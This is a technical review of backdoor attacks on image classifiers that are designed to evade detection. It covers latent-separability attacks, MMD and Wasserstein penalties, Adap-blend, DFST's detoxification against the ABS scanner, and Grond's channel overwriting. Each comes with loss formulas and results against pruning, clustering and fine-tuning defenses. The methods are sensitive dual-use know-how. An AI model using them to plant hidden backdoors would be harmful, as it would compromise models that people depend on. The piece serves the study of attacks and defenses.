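The pruning-aware attack of 2018 changed which neurons carry a backdoor. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) describes an attack that instead makes the network's latent representations of clean and triggered images similar. Many defenders look for a difference between these representations as the sign of a backdoor. A supply-chain attacker controls the training loss, so they can add a penalty on that difference to shrink it during training.

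Tan and Shokri designed one attack against a specific pruning rule and another against any defense that compares representations. Both attacks start from an ordinary backdoor, a 4-by-4-pixel white square stamped on 5% of the training images. They used the VGG and DenseNet architectures and the CIFAR-10 and German traffic sign datasets.

### Turning down the backdoor neurons

The targeted attack exploits the pruning rule of Neural Cleanse, which removes neurons in order of the gap between their mean activations on clean and triggered images. The attacker works in three steps:

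1. The attacker trains an ordinary backdoored network with parameters $\theta$.
2. The attacker runs the defender's pruning on it until clean accuracy has fallen by 8%, and records the pruned neurons as the backdoor set $N_b$.
3. The attacker trains the network further, to new parameters $\theta'$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta'}(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{rep}\big(z_{\theta'}(x),z_{target}(x)\big),\qquad z^{n}_{target}(x)=\begin{cases}k\cdot z^{n}_{\theta}(x) & n\in N_b\\ z^{n}_{\theta}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

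The first term is the usual classification error, with the target class as the correct label for triggered images. The second is the mean squared difference between the network's latent representation $z_{\theta'}(x)$ and a template, which is the old activations with those of the backdoor neurons multiplied by a factor $k$. Tan and Shokri set $k$ to 0.00001 for DenseNet on traffic signs and to 0.000001 for VGG on CIFAR-10.

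Suppose a backdoor neuron averages 1 on clean images and 6 on triggered ones, a gap of 5. Multiplying both averages by 0.00001 shrinks the gap to 0.00005. A clean neuron with a gap of 0.3, which used to be far down the defender's list, now ranks above the backdoor neuron. Larger outgoing weights can make up for the smaller activation and keep the backdoor working. If the neuron originally fed the target class through a weight of 0.2, the trigger added $5\times0.2=1$ to that class's score. With a weight of 20,000, it still adds $0.00005\times20{,}000=1$.

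Pruning removed the ordinary backdoor from the traffic-sign DenseNet but lowered clean accuracy by about 8%. After the targeted attack, pruning removed clean neurons first, so clean accuracy collapsed while attack success rose. Tan and Shokri attribute the rise to the backdoor signal becoming relatively stronger as competing signals disappear.

This attack hides the amplitude of the backdoor neurons but does not spread the backdoor across more of them, so the set $N_b$ stays as small as before. In the example above, a defender could recover the original ranking by multiplying each gap by the size of the neuron's outgoing weight. The attacker also has to know the pruning rule in advance, so Tan and Shokri then developed a version that does not depend on one.

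### Training against a discriminator

For the general attack, the attacker divides the network in two. The earlier layers $H$ turn an image into its latent representation, and the later layers $C$ turn that into a class. A separate small network, the discriminator $D$, receives $H(x)$ and estimates the probability that the image contains the trigger. Let $B(x)$ be 1 for a triggered image and 0 for a clean one. The discriminator trains to minimize

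$$\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big)=-B(x)\log D(H(x))-\big(1-B(x)\big)\log\big(1-D(H(x))\big)$$

which is small when $D$ gives a high probability to the right answer. The classifier trains at the same time to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big)$$

The first term again trains the classifier to assign clean images to their true classes and triggered images to the target class. The second term is subtracted, so the classifier's loss falls when the discriminator's loss rises. Training therefore moves $H$ toward representations from which $D$ cannot detect the trigger. Tan and Shokri set $\lambda$ between 10 and 50.

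The distributions of clean and triggered representations can never be identical while the attack works. The later layers receive only $H(x)$, so if the two distributions matched exactly, the network would put about 10% of triggered CIFAR-10 images in the target class, just as it does with clean images. The attacker can instead make the representations of triggered images resemble those of clean images *from the target class*, which is enough against defenders who examine one class at a time.

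Tan and Shokri tested two such defenses that filter the training data. With spectral signatures, the defender finds the direction along which the representations of one class vary most and discards the images with the most extreme values along it. With activation clustering, the defender splits the class into two clusters and discards the one that looks poisoned. In both cases, the defender then trains a new network on the remaining images. The table gives the results for the general attack. The adjusted Rand index is 1 when the clusters separate clean from triggered images perfectly and about 0 when the split is random.

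| Network and data | Poisoned images left by spectral signatures | Attack success after retraining | Rand index of the clusters | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.0% | 97.3% | 0.182 | 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 68.5% | 89.9% | 0.271 | 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 46.9% | 97.3% | 0.0006 | 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 54.4% | 90.3% | 0.642 | 74.3% |

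Against the ordinary backdoor, spectral signatures missed at most 2.4% of the poisoned images and reduced attack success to at most 1.5%, while clustering reduced attack success to at most 1.9%. On CIFAR-10, the spectral filter discards 46.5% of the images labeled as the target class, so discarding the same number at random would leave 53.5% of the poisoned ones. Against the adversarially embedded backdoor, the filter did about as well as random selection.

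The table gives attack success rates for the newly trained networks, not the attacker's. Each new network learned the backdoor from the poisoned images that the filter had missed. Spectral filtering missed a thousand or more, and about 50 can be enough to implant a backdoor. The defender trains without a discriminator, so the new network's representations of clean and poisoned images would presumably separate again, and a second round of filtering might catch much of what the first one missed. The setting is also a little odd, because the defender needs both the attacker's model and training data but must use the model only to clean the data.

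Pruning was harder to evade than the filters. Tan and Shokri needed 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, to resist it, compared with 30 to defeat the filters. A defender can still remove the backdoor completely by pruning the resulting VGG network, but this reduces its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The network was noticeably less resistant to pruning than one trained with the targeted attack.

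The comparison covers fewer networks than the filtering tests. Tan and Shokri excluded DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and VGG on traffic signs because pruning had already failed there on the ordinary backdoor, with clean accuracy falling below 40% before the backdoor was gone. That leaves two settings in which pruning worked against the ordinary backdoor.

Accuracy probably dropped to 20% because the classes share neurons. Once triggered images produce activations similar to those of clean target-class images, the neurons with the largest activation gaps are those that distinguish the target class from the others. If only the target class relied on these neurons, pruning them would ruin one class in ten. Accuracy fell much further, so the other classes must have used many of them too. As with the pruning-aware attack, this suggests that the backdoor and the clean task share neurons, but it does not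 show how many neurons the backdoor needs.

### Measuring the distance directly

Several later attackers replaced the discriminator with an explicit measure of distance. Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, train the classifier together with a generator that produces a faint noise pattern for each image, which serves as the trigger. The generator's loss includes

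$$R=\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\mathcal{C}|}W\big(w_j^{\top}Z_{clean},\,w_j^{\top}Z_{trig}\big)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

where $Z_{clean}$ and $Z_{trig}$ are the two sets of latent representations, $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of classes and $w_j$ holds the output layer's normalized weights for class $j$. Each product $w_j^{\top}Z$ reduces every representation to a single number. The Wasserstein distance $W$ between two equally large sets of numbers is easy to compute: one sorts both sets and compares them rank by rank.

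The attack reached 99% success on CIFAR-10 with 94% clean accuracy. In the four combinations of network and dataset that Tan and Shokri used, the Rand index was at most 0.10. When Doan and colleagues applied the 2018 pruning method, attack success never fell much faster than clean accuracy. Some difference remained in the latent space, where the distance between triggered and clean images on CIFAR-10 was 0.084, compared with 0.253 for WaNet and 0.027 between two random sets of clean images.

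The penalty $R$ covers only the differences between the two distributions that the output layer can use. Doan and colleagues offer a proof that $R$ is zero only when the distributions are identical, but this cannot be right for their CIFAR-10 network, which has ten classes and a representation of 512 numbers. Shifting every triggered representation in a direction perpendicular to all ten weight vectors would make the distributions differ without changing $R$. A defender can search these perpendicular directions, although clustering found little there.

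Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DEFEAT*, compare each triggered image with its own clean original. They attach a small auxiliary classifier $h^{(l)}$ to each of several late layers and train it on clean images while the main network stays fixed. They then train the backdoor with the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{lf}=\operatorname{mean}\Big(\sum_{l}\lambda^{(l)}\big|h^{(l)}(z_x^{(l)})-h^{(l)}(z_{T(x)}^{(l)})\big|\Big)$$

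where $z_x^{(l)}$ and $z_{T(x)}^{(l)}$ are layer $l$'s activations for the image without and with the trigger, and $\lambda^{(l)}$ is the layer's share of the penalty. A dog with the trigger should still look like a dog in these layers, even though the network finally reports the target class. The penalty therefore pulls against the attack itself, and training has to settle on a compromise. The cost was small on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-34 network reached 99.98% attack success and 92.25% clean accuracy, compared with 92.33% for a network without a backdoor.

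In the pruning test, Zhao and colleagues removed 95% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network. Attack success stayed above 90%, while clean accuracy dropped to about 60%. This shows robustness to pruning, as they claim, but it is also evidence against a spread-out backdoor, because a trigger that still works with one neuron in twenty does not need many neurons in that layer. Neural attention distillation, a defense that fine-tunes the network under the guidance of a second one, worked better than pruning. It cut attack success on ten ImageNet classes from 98.98% to 79.99%, though it cut the five other attacks in the test to 36% or less.

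### More than one layer

Most of these penalties apply to a single late layer, and a defender can look elsewhere. Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, measured how far apart clean and triggered images are at three depths in the network. Their main measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y)=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

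Here $m$ and $n$ are the sizes of the two sets, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two vectors are. The first two terms average the similarity within each set, and the last subtracts the similarity between the two sets. If the sets come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero.

In ordinary backdoored networks, the differences were large at all three depths. Triggered images were often further from clean images of the target class than the nearest other class was. Xia and colleagues then added the MMD between triggered images and clean images of the target class to the training loss. When they penalized only the last of the three layers, the difference there shrank, but at the earliest layer it grew slightly. Activation clustering at that layer still identified triggered CIFAR-10 images with an F1 score of 0.962. (F1 combines the share of triggered images found with the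 share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

Penalizing all three layers closed this gap. The F1 scores of activation clustering fell from 0.979–0.997 to 0.546–0.645. Half of the test images were triggered, so flagging every image would have scored higher, at 0.667. Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.7% to 90.2%, and attack success from 99.3% to 99.2%.

But defenses that do not compare representations were less affected. Neural Cleanse could still reconstruct patch triggers from these networks, more reliably on CIFAR-10 than on face photographs. Pruning worked less well than on ordinary backdoors, even when Xia and colleagues gave the pruning rule the true trigger. On the face networks, clean accuracy and attack success usually both fell sharply at the same time.

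*Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong and colleagues, 2022) also forces triggered and clean representations to mix, and uses a trigger that alters fewer than 1% of the pixels. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) reports Rand indexes of 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on Tiny ImageNet, well below those of BadNets and WaNet but far from what a random split would give. The defense *FLARE* (2024) pools abnormal activations from all hidden layers before clustering, because the layer where poisoned images stand out varies.

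### Adap-blend: similar representations through poisoned data

All the attacks so far require the attacker to control training. Xia and colleagues briefly tried an attack that didn't. They designed a trigger that changed a clean network's latent representations only slightly, poisoned a dataset with it, and trained a new network on that dataset in the usual way. The new network learned the backdoor in an easier, less concealed way.

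Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, had more success by making the easy way unavailable. Their Adap-blend attack mixes a second picture faintly into an image as the trigger, and changes the ordinary recipe in three places:

- Half of the poisoned images get the target label. The other half contain the trigger but keep their true labels. The network can no longer learn that the trigger always means the target class, and has to take the rest of the picture into account.
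- The attacker cuts the trigger picture into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each training image, so that the poisoned images do not all share one pattern.
- The trigger is fainter in training, with an opacity of 15%, than in use, where the attacker applies the whole picture at 20%. The stronger version overcomes the resistance that the correctly labeled images create.

With 150 images of each kind, Adap-blend succeeded 76.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was 91.6%, compared with 92.0% without poisoning. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four filters tested, found 96.4% of the poisoned images from the plain Blend attack but only 6.9% of those from Adap-blend. The correctly labeled images account for much of Adap-blend's ability to evade SPECTRE. Without them, attack success rose to 89.0%, but SPECTRE found 67.3% of the poisoned images. With 450 correctly labeled images,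 SPECTRE found none of the poisoned ones, and attack success fell to 56.5%.

The representations of clean and poisoned images still differed somewhat. Qi and colleagues, knowing which images were poisoned, fitted the best straight boundary between the two groups. The groups were much closer together than for other attacks but did not fully overlap. The concealment also weakened as they added poisoned images, and was markedly worse by 1,000.

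Xu and colleagues retested Adap-blend on CIFAR-10 in their 2025 comparison. CLP left its attack success at 99.62%, while RNP cut it to 1.56% but sharply reduced clean accuracy. Among defenses that retrain the network, plain fine-tuning left attack success at 98.73%, while Min and colleagues' feature-shift tuning, which first randomizes the final layer, cut it to 1.19% and kept clean accuracy at 90.91%.

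Neither of the two successful defenses compares clean and triggered representations, so making them similar unsurprisingly gave no protection. CLP failed, so the important channels did not have extreme weights. The backdoor may be spread across many channels, or it may rely on a few that look ordinary. RNP greatly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the backdoor shares filters with the clean task. Xu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, far more than the number at which Qi and colleagues saw the concealment deteriorate, so their result does not show how the original attack, with its 300 images, would fare against the same defenses.

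### Why similar representations can hide a concentrated backdoor

A backdoored network could have a single neuron in an early layer that outputs 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. When active, this neuron suppresses the image's own features through its outgoing connections and produces the target class's typical pattern across all 512 neurons of the latent layer. A defender who compares triggered images with clean images of the target class in that layer finds no difference. Every neuron in the latent layer takes part in the backdoor, but removing the one early neuron disables it.

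If a late layer represents an image of a dog with the trigger as a car, earlier layers must have detected the trigger and replaced the dog's features. They may do this with one neuron or a thousand, and the late layer looks the same either way. Adding penalties to earlier layers moves the detection closer to the input but cannot eliminate it, because the images themselves differ by the trigger.

TAC avoids this blind spot because it compares each image with its own triggered version instead of comparing two groups. In the example, the early neuron changes by 1 on every image, so it stands out. The latent neurons also change, because the trigger turns a dog's representation into a car's, even though the triggered images as a group match the clean cars. So an attacker can remove the difference between the groups while TAC stays high.

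Real networks seem to behave this way. Xu and colleagues used the true trigger to rank neurons by TAC, then pruned them in that order. For each of the ten earlier attacks they tried, some cutoff erased the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. They conclude that attacks designed to make triggered and clean representations similar still leave prominent backdoor neurons. Their comparison did not include either of Tan and Shokri's attacks.

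## Attacks on neuron stimulation: the ABS adaptive test and DFST

Even if an attacker matches the latent representations of clean and triggered images, one early neuron may still detect the trigger. ABS searches for such neurons by stimulating neurons one at a time, which works only if a single neuron, or a very small group, can change the output.

Suppose the target class needs 10 more units of score to win, and no neuron can add more than 5 at any activation. A trigger that adds 0.6 through each of 20 neurons supplies 12 units, so the attack succeeds. A defender who stimulates the same 20 neurons one at a time gains at most 5 units each time, so no test reaches the 10 needed. The next stage of ABS would probably fail too, because its trigger search penalizes changes in the layer's other neurons, which discourages a trigger that raises 20 neurons together. The code that Liu released for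 a later backdoor-detection competition adds a term that raises the target class's score directly, so the search depends less on the chosen neuron.

In this example, the low ceiling on each neuron protects the backdoor more than the use of 20 neurons does. Two neurons at their maximum of 5 would also supply the 10 units, and a layer of 512 neurons has only 130,816 pairs to test. If each neuron could add at most 1 unit, the defender would have to stimulate ten at once, and the layer contains about $3\times10^{20}$ groups of ten. To defeat stimulation, an attacker has to limit how much each neuron can change the output at any activation an image can produce, which is harder than limiting its effect when the trigger is present.

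The range of activations that images can produce helps distinguish compromised neurons from harmless ones. In a network for handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found one of each with similar stimulation curves. No input raised the harmless neuron's activation above 1.8, where it had no effect on the output, but a triggered image raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

### Penalties that even out activations

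The ABS paper includes a test of attackers who know how the scanner works. Liu and colleagues trained backdoored networks with the usual classification loss plus $\lambda$ times a penalty, which they hoped would force several neurons to share the work. They tried three penalties. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which the trigger changes it, these are

$$P_{std}=\operatorname{std}_i(a_i),\qquad P_{mean}=\operatorname{mean}_i(\Delta_i^2),\qquad P_{max}=\max_i(\Delta_i^2)$$

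with the squared changes averaged over images. $P_{std}$ evens out the activations within a layer, so that no neuron stands out. $P_{mean}$ reduces the trigger's average effect on the neurons, and $P_{max}$ reduces its effect on the neuron that reacts most.

Liu and colleagues applied each penalty to three architectures on CIFAR-10: Network in Network (NiN), VGG and ResNet110. They increased $\lambda$ until clean accuracy dropped by about 3 points or, in a few cases, until the penalty was close to zero. Attack success stayed at 100%. ABS still detected every network, but it had to build triggers for the 40 highest-ranked neurons instead of the usual ten.

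The penalties therefore pushed the compromised neurons down the ranking without hiding them. Building triggers for ten neurons took about 17 minutes on ResNet110, so the wider search of 40 would take more than an hour. The wider search also makes ABS more likely to flag a strong natural feature, like the deer antlers, as a trigger. Liu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for clean networks at this setting.

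The attack may also have reduced clean accuracy by more than 3 points. Liu and colleagues plot accuracies of at most 88% for the VGG networks, whereas their clean VGG networks averaged 92.7%. They probably measured the 3-point drop from a lower baseline.

The penalties probably did not spread the backdoor much. They act on activations, but ABS measures how far a change in activation moves the output. When $P_{max}$ is near zero and the attack still always works, later layers must be responding strongly to a very small change. A defender who stimulates such a neuron far beyond its usual range could see a larger effect than they would have without the penalty. Tan and Shokri's targeted attack has the same weakness because it enlarges outgoing weights. $P_{std}$ also had limited success in the deepest network, ResNet110, where the standard deviation ranged from 60.5 down to about 25 across models,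 so activations remained quite uneven. A more direct attack would penalize the rise in the target class's score that ABS computes for each neuron. Liu and colleagues did not try this, and left more sophisticated attacks to later work.

In a separate experiment on 15 backdoored NiN networks, they changed the trigger search to maximize the summed activation of all the compromised neurons that ABS had found. The resulting triggers looked no better than those built from one neuron, and both kinds had very high success rates. But each compromised neuron in these networks was already enough by itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether ABS could find neurons that work only as a group.

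### Evading ABS with two neurons

A backdoor can break the one-neuron assumption with only a few neurons. Veldanda and Garg trained a network whose backdoor responds only when the image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square, and report that it easily evades ABS. *FaceHack* (2020), a paper on backdoors in face recognition, attributes this kind of evasion to two neurons being responsible for the backdoor when the trigger combines two patterns, and cites an experiment by Veldanda and colleagues with a circle and a square.

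Liu and colleagues had excluded combinations of triggers from the attacks that ABS is meant to detect, so this is a known gap. But it shows that evading ABS is weak evidence that a backdoor is spread across many neurons. If two neurons carry the backdoor, a defender who can find them may still be able to prune them, and stimulating neurons in pairs might be enough to find them.

When a trigger activates several neurons, this is also only weak evidence that the backdoor needs them all. *FaceHack* reports that triggers based on facial characteristics strongly activate multiple neurons in the second-to-last layer of all eight networks tested, but these neurons may be redundant, like those in the ordinary backdoors that ABS detected.

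Another way around ABS is to restrict the trigger to one source class. ABS keeps the smallest rise in score across all images, so a neuron that affects only horse images will rank low. Liu and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with ten triggers, each of which made the network classify images from one class as the next class. They gave ABS five additional images per class, and it found nine of the ten triggers, missing the one that made the network classify horses as ships. But on a clean network, the same procedure produced a "trigger" for deer with a 100% success rate.

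Two other papers report more general evasion. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) strengthens the Trojan attack by optimizing it with full access to ABS. The stronger version evaded ABS on CIFAR-10, especially with large triggers. The test used a reimplementation of ABS that may differ from the original.

*An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses ABS to identify compromised neurons and then deactivates them. The attack still succeeded 97.67% of the time on CIFAR-10 and at least 93.88% of the time on five other datasets. The paper suggests this is because the triggers change the distribution of activations across the network instead of exciting a few neurons abnormally. Redundancy could produce the same result, because if any one of several neurons is enough to activate the backdoor, it survives when a defender misses one.

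### How DFST trains against the scanner

In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a search similar to that of ABS into the attacker's training. Three of the four authors had also worked on ABS. Their attack, DFST, requires a supply-chain attacker.

The trigger is a change of style that makes a picture look as if someone had taken it at sunset. To produce it, the attacker trains a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators that translate between two sets of pictures. One generator, $G$, turns ordinary training images into sunset images, and the other, $F$, turns them back. Two discriminators check whether the results look like real members of each set. To keep the content of a picture $x$ intact, training also penalizes the difference between the original and its version after a round trip:

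$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}_{s}\lVert G(F(s))-s\rVert_1$$

where $s$ is a picture from the sunset set. Cheng and colleagues used 250 sunset pictures and 10% of the training images from each class. The attacker keeps $G$ secret and uses it as the trigger, which alters every picture differently.

The attacker then poisons the training data in the usual way, which on CIFAR-10 means giving 2% of the images the sunset style and the target label. The network soon learns the backdoor, but often through a shortcut. In one example, the sunset images had a purplish tint, and a simple purple filter was enough to make the network predict the target class. ABS can reconstruct a color filter like this from a compromised neuron.

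Cheng and colleagues remove such shortcuts by a process they call detoxification:

1. The attacker runs clean images and their triggered versions through the network and compares each neuron's activations. A neuron counts as compromised if the trigger raises its activation by more than a set fraction of the largest activation in the layer, and also by more than a set multiple of its own clean activation.
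2. The attacker trains a second, simpler generator, the feature injector, to add whatever feature a compromised neuron responds to.
3. The attacker applies the injector to clean images, gives the results their *correct* labels, and retrains the network with them. On CIFAR-10, each round adds images equal to 1% of the training set.
4. The attacker repeats these steps until the injector can no longer find a feature that works, or the computing budget runs out.

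For an image $x$ and its altered version $x'$, the injector minimizes

$$-w_1\,a_n(x')+w_2\,D(x,x')-w_3\,\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')-w_4\log p_t(x')$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of the compromised neuron, $D$ is the change in the other neurons of its layer, SSIM measures how similar the two pictures look, and $p_t$ is the probability of the target class. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ balance the four aims. The search looks for a modest change to the picture that excites one neuron, leaves the others in its layer unchanged and activates the backdoor, which is almost the same thing ABS searches for.

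After the network is trained on purple images with correct labels, purple alone no longer predicts the target class, so the network has to rely on another part of the sunset style. Adap-blend's correctly labeled triggered images have a similar effect. The features in the first two rounds were mainly color filters, and those in the third round were more complex.

If the injector could reproduce the entire sunset style, retraining with correct labels would erase the backdoor as well. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave the injector a slightly simpler structure than the trigger generator, so the attack removes only the features that the injector can express.

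### Accuracy, cost and detection

The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, both in percent, for the nine networks that Cheng and colleagues attacked. The last column gives the number of neurons from which ABS could reconstruct a trigger before detoxification.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy before the attack | After poisoning | After detoxification | Neurons usable by ABS |
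|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiN, CIFAR-10 | 91.4 | 91.6 / 97.8 | 89.9 / 97.0 | 1 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 93.0 / 98.0 | 92.8 / 99.9 | 4 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 91.8 | 92.2 / 98.5 | 90.0 / 97.6 | 2 |
| NiN, traffic signs | 96.3 | 96.7 / 99.7 | 96.3 / 98.8 | 3 |
| VGG, traffic signs | 97.3 | 96.6 / 98.9 | 96.2 / 98.7 | 5 |
| ResNet32, traffic signs | 96.7 | 96.9 / 99.9 | 96.7 / 98.0 | 0 |
| VGG, faces | 83.1 | 80.7 / 85.2 | not reported | 0 |
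| ResNet50, faces | 81.9 | 79.4 / 92.0 | not reported | 0 |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 91.2 | 90.4 / 99.0 | not reported | 0 |

Poisoning alone lowers accuracy on the larger images from 91.2% to 90.4% on ImageNet and from 83.1% to 80.7% on faces. In the six networks with figures for the finished attack, detoxification lowers accuracy a little further. The largest total loss among these six is 1.8 points, for ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, and attack success remains at 97% or above in all of them.

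The extra computing time is moderate. On a single graphics card, training the CycleGAN took about 5 hours, poisoning between 15 and 90 minutes, and detoxification between 1 and 2.5 hours. An attacker spends this time once per model and can reuse the trigger generator for other networks on the same data.

ABS detected five of the nine networks before detoxification and none afterwards. Nothing else about the attack changed, so those five are good evidence that detoxification defeats ABS. The other four had already evaded ABS with the sunset trigger alone, so their evasion can't be attributed to detoxification. Neural Cleanse missed all nine because it searches for a small patch, and this trigger changes the whole image.

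The sunset style changes the image noticeably, however. Networks without a backdoor classified only 55% to 61% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with more than 91% of ordinary ones.

### What happens to the compromised neurons

Cheng and colleagues examined the six networks trained on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs after each round of detoxification. In every layer, they counted the compromised neurons and trained a separate feature injector on each one to test whether that neuron alone was enough to reconstruct a working trigger. They show the counts for VGG on traffic signs and say that the other networks behaved similarly. The number of compromised neurons fell from round to round, especially in the shallow layers, and the number that yielded a working trigger fell faster.

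Cheng and colleagues conclude that a search based on one neuron fails because the remaining compromised neurons combine with others to represent more complex features. The experiment is consistent with this but does not establish it, since the search would also fail if a single deep neuron responded to a feature that the injector is too simple to produce. Training the injector on groups of neurons could have separated the two explanations. If a group yielded a working trigger when its members individually did not, the neurons would have to be acting together. Cheng and colleagues say their algorithm extends easily to several neurons, but they report no such test.

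The count of compromised neurons can fall even as "a larger set of neurons" comes to represent the trigger, as the paper describes, because a neuron counts as compromised only if its activation changes by more than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 5 and the trigger raises 10 neurons by 12 units each, the count is 10. If retraining then spreads the same total change evenly over 40 neurons, each rises by only 3 units and the count drops to zero.

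But the count would also fall if the backdoor moved from many shallow neurons to a few deep ones. The figures show that fewer neurons react strongly, but not how many react weakly or how many the backdoor needs. Later measurements do not suggest that the trigger's effect became unusually faint, since *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) found a higher TAC for DFST than for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

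### The 2025 retest

Evading ABS did not make DFST resistant to other defenses. Xu and colleagues included DFST in their comparison on CIFAR-10. All figures are in percent.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.23 | 100 |
| Fine-pruning | 94.79 | 93.84 |
| ANP | 94.64 | 3.72 |
| CLP | 92.43 | 3.53 |
| RNP | 93.29 | 12.68 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 95.01 | 2.07 |

ANP and plain fine-tuning nearly eliminate the backdoor while reducing clean accuracy by less than 1 point. Only fine-pruning fails, which is strange because it includes a round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone reduces attack success to 2.07%, so pruning some dormant neurons first should not leave it at 93.84%. The two defenses probably used different training settings, but Xu and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

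The fine-tuning result also conflicts with the original paper. Cheng and colleagues trained their six detoxified networks further on clean images with adversarial noise, which consists of small pixel changes optimized to cause errors. Attack success never fell below 94.3%. The learning rate may explain much of the difference, since it largely determined whether BadNets survived in Pham and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues also used a different architecture and poisoned more of the data, which tends to make fine-tuning more effective. The 17 defenses in the retest did not include ABS, so it is unclear whether the scanner would have missed this network.

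CLP's success shows that the backdoor depended on channels that amplify their input unusually strongly, which a defender could identify from the weights alone. At least for this network, that result does not fit Li, Jiang and Yi's suggestion that DFST may produce backdoor filters with small weights. Detoxification gives the attacker no reason to avoid large weights. It removes features that a generator can reconstruct from single neurons, but does not limit how strongly a channel amplifies its input, which CLP measures, or how sensitive a neuron is to noise in its weights, which ANP measures.

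## Grond and adversarial backdoor injection

Detoxification hid DFST from ABS, but it left channels that a defender could identify from the weights alone. Xu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in every earlier attack they tested in their 2025 comparison of 12 attacks and 17 defenses. Four of the defenses prune the network, five fine-tune it, five decide whether a network contains a backdoor, two look for triggers in incoming images, and one screens the training data. On CIFAR-10, each attack failed against at least one defense that prunes or fine-tunes. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that evens out unusually large weights, worked best, cutting every attack's success rate to below 24%.

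Most of these attacks hide the trigger in the image or in the latent representation, but their training does not stop a few channels from acquiring large weights. Grond, which Xu and colleagues propose, adds that restriction and is the clearest attempt to spread a backdoor over many neurons on purpose. A supply-chain attacker trains the network on images with a faint trigger and, after every pass through the data, overwrites the channels whose weights stand out. Xu and colleagues call the overwriting step adversarial backdoor injection because it trains the backdoor against a defense, just as adversarial training trains a network on attacks so that it learns to resist them.

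### A faint pattern that already suggests the target class

Grond's trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern of small pixel changes that pushes almost any image toward a chosen class. The attacker first trains a surrogate network on clean data and then solves

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell\big(f_{sur}(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

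where $f_{sur}$ is the surrogate, $t$ is the target class, $\ell$ is the classification error and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. The search starts from a random pattern. At each step, the attacker adds the pattern to a batch of training images, adjusts it to make the surrogate more likely to report the target class, and trims any change larger than $\epsilon$. The standard method for finding adversarial perturbations, projected gradient descent (PGD), does this for one image at a time. Grond's version does it for all images together, so the result works on images in general.

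On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, a change too small for people to notice. The target class is "bird", and the attacker adds the pattern to some of the bird images in the training set without changing their labels. A poisoning rate of 5% means 2,500 images, or half the birds in the training set. Once the network is in use, the attacker can add the same pattern to any image.

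Attack success depends heavily on the pattern. When Xu and colleagues replaced the universal pattern with random noise of the same strength, attack success was 1.28% before any defense, presumably because the network could recognize the birds without learning the noise. Ordinary PGD, which gives every image its own perturbation, reached 69.33% before defense and 24.56% after FT-SAM, compared with 98.04% and 80.07% for the universal pattern.

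### Overwriting the channels that stand out

The second part of Grond uses UCLC, the bound on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input. At the end of each epoch, the attacker computes it for every channel and applies the rule

$$\theta_l^{(k)}:=\begin{cases}\operatorname{mean}(\theta_l) & \text{if }\ \sigma(\theta_l^{(k)})>\operatorname{mean}(\sigma(\theta_l))+u\cdot\operatorname{std}(\sigma(\theta_l))\\[2pt] \theta_l^{(k)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

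where $\theta_l^{(k)}$ holds the weights of channel $k$ in layer $l$, $\sigma$ is the UCLC of those weights, and $u$ is 3. A channel above the cutoff receives the average of all the filters in its layer. Xu and colleagues first tried setting such channels to zero, as a defender would, but training then failed to converge.

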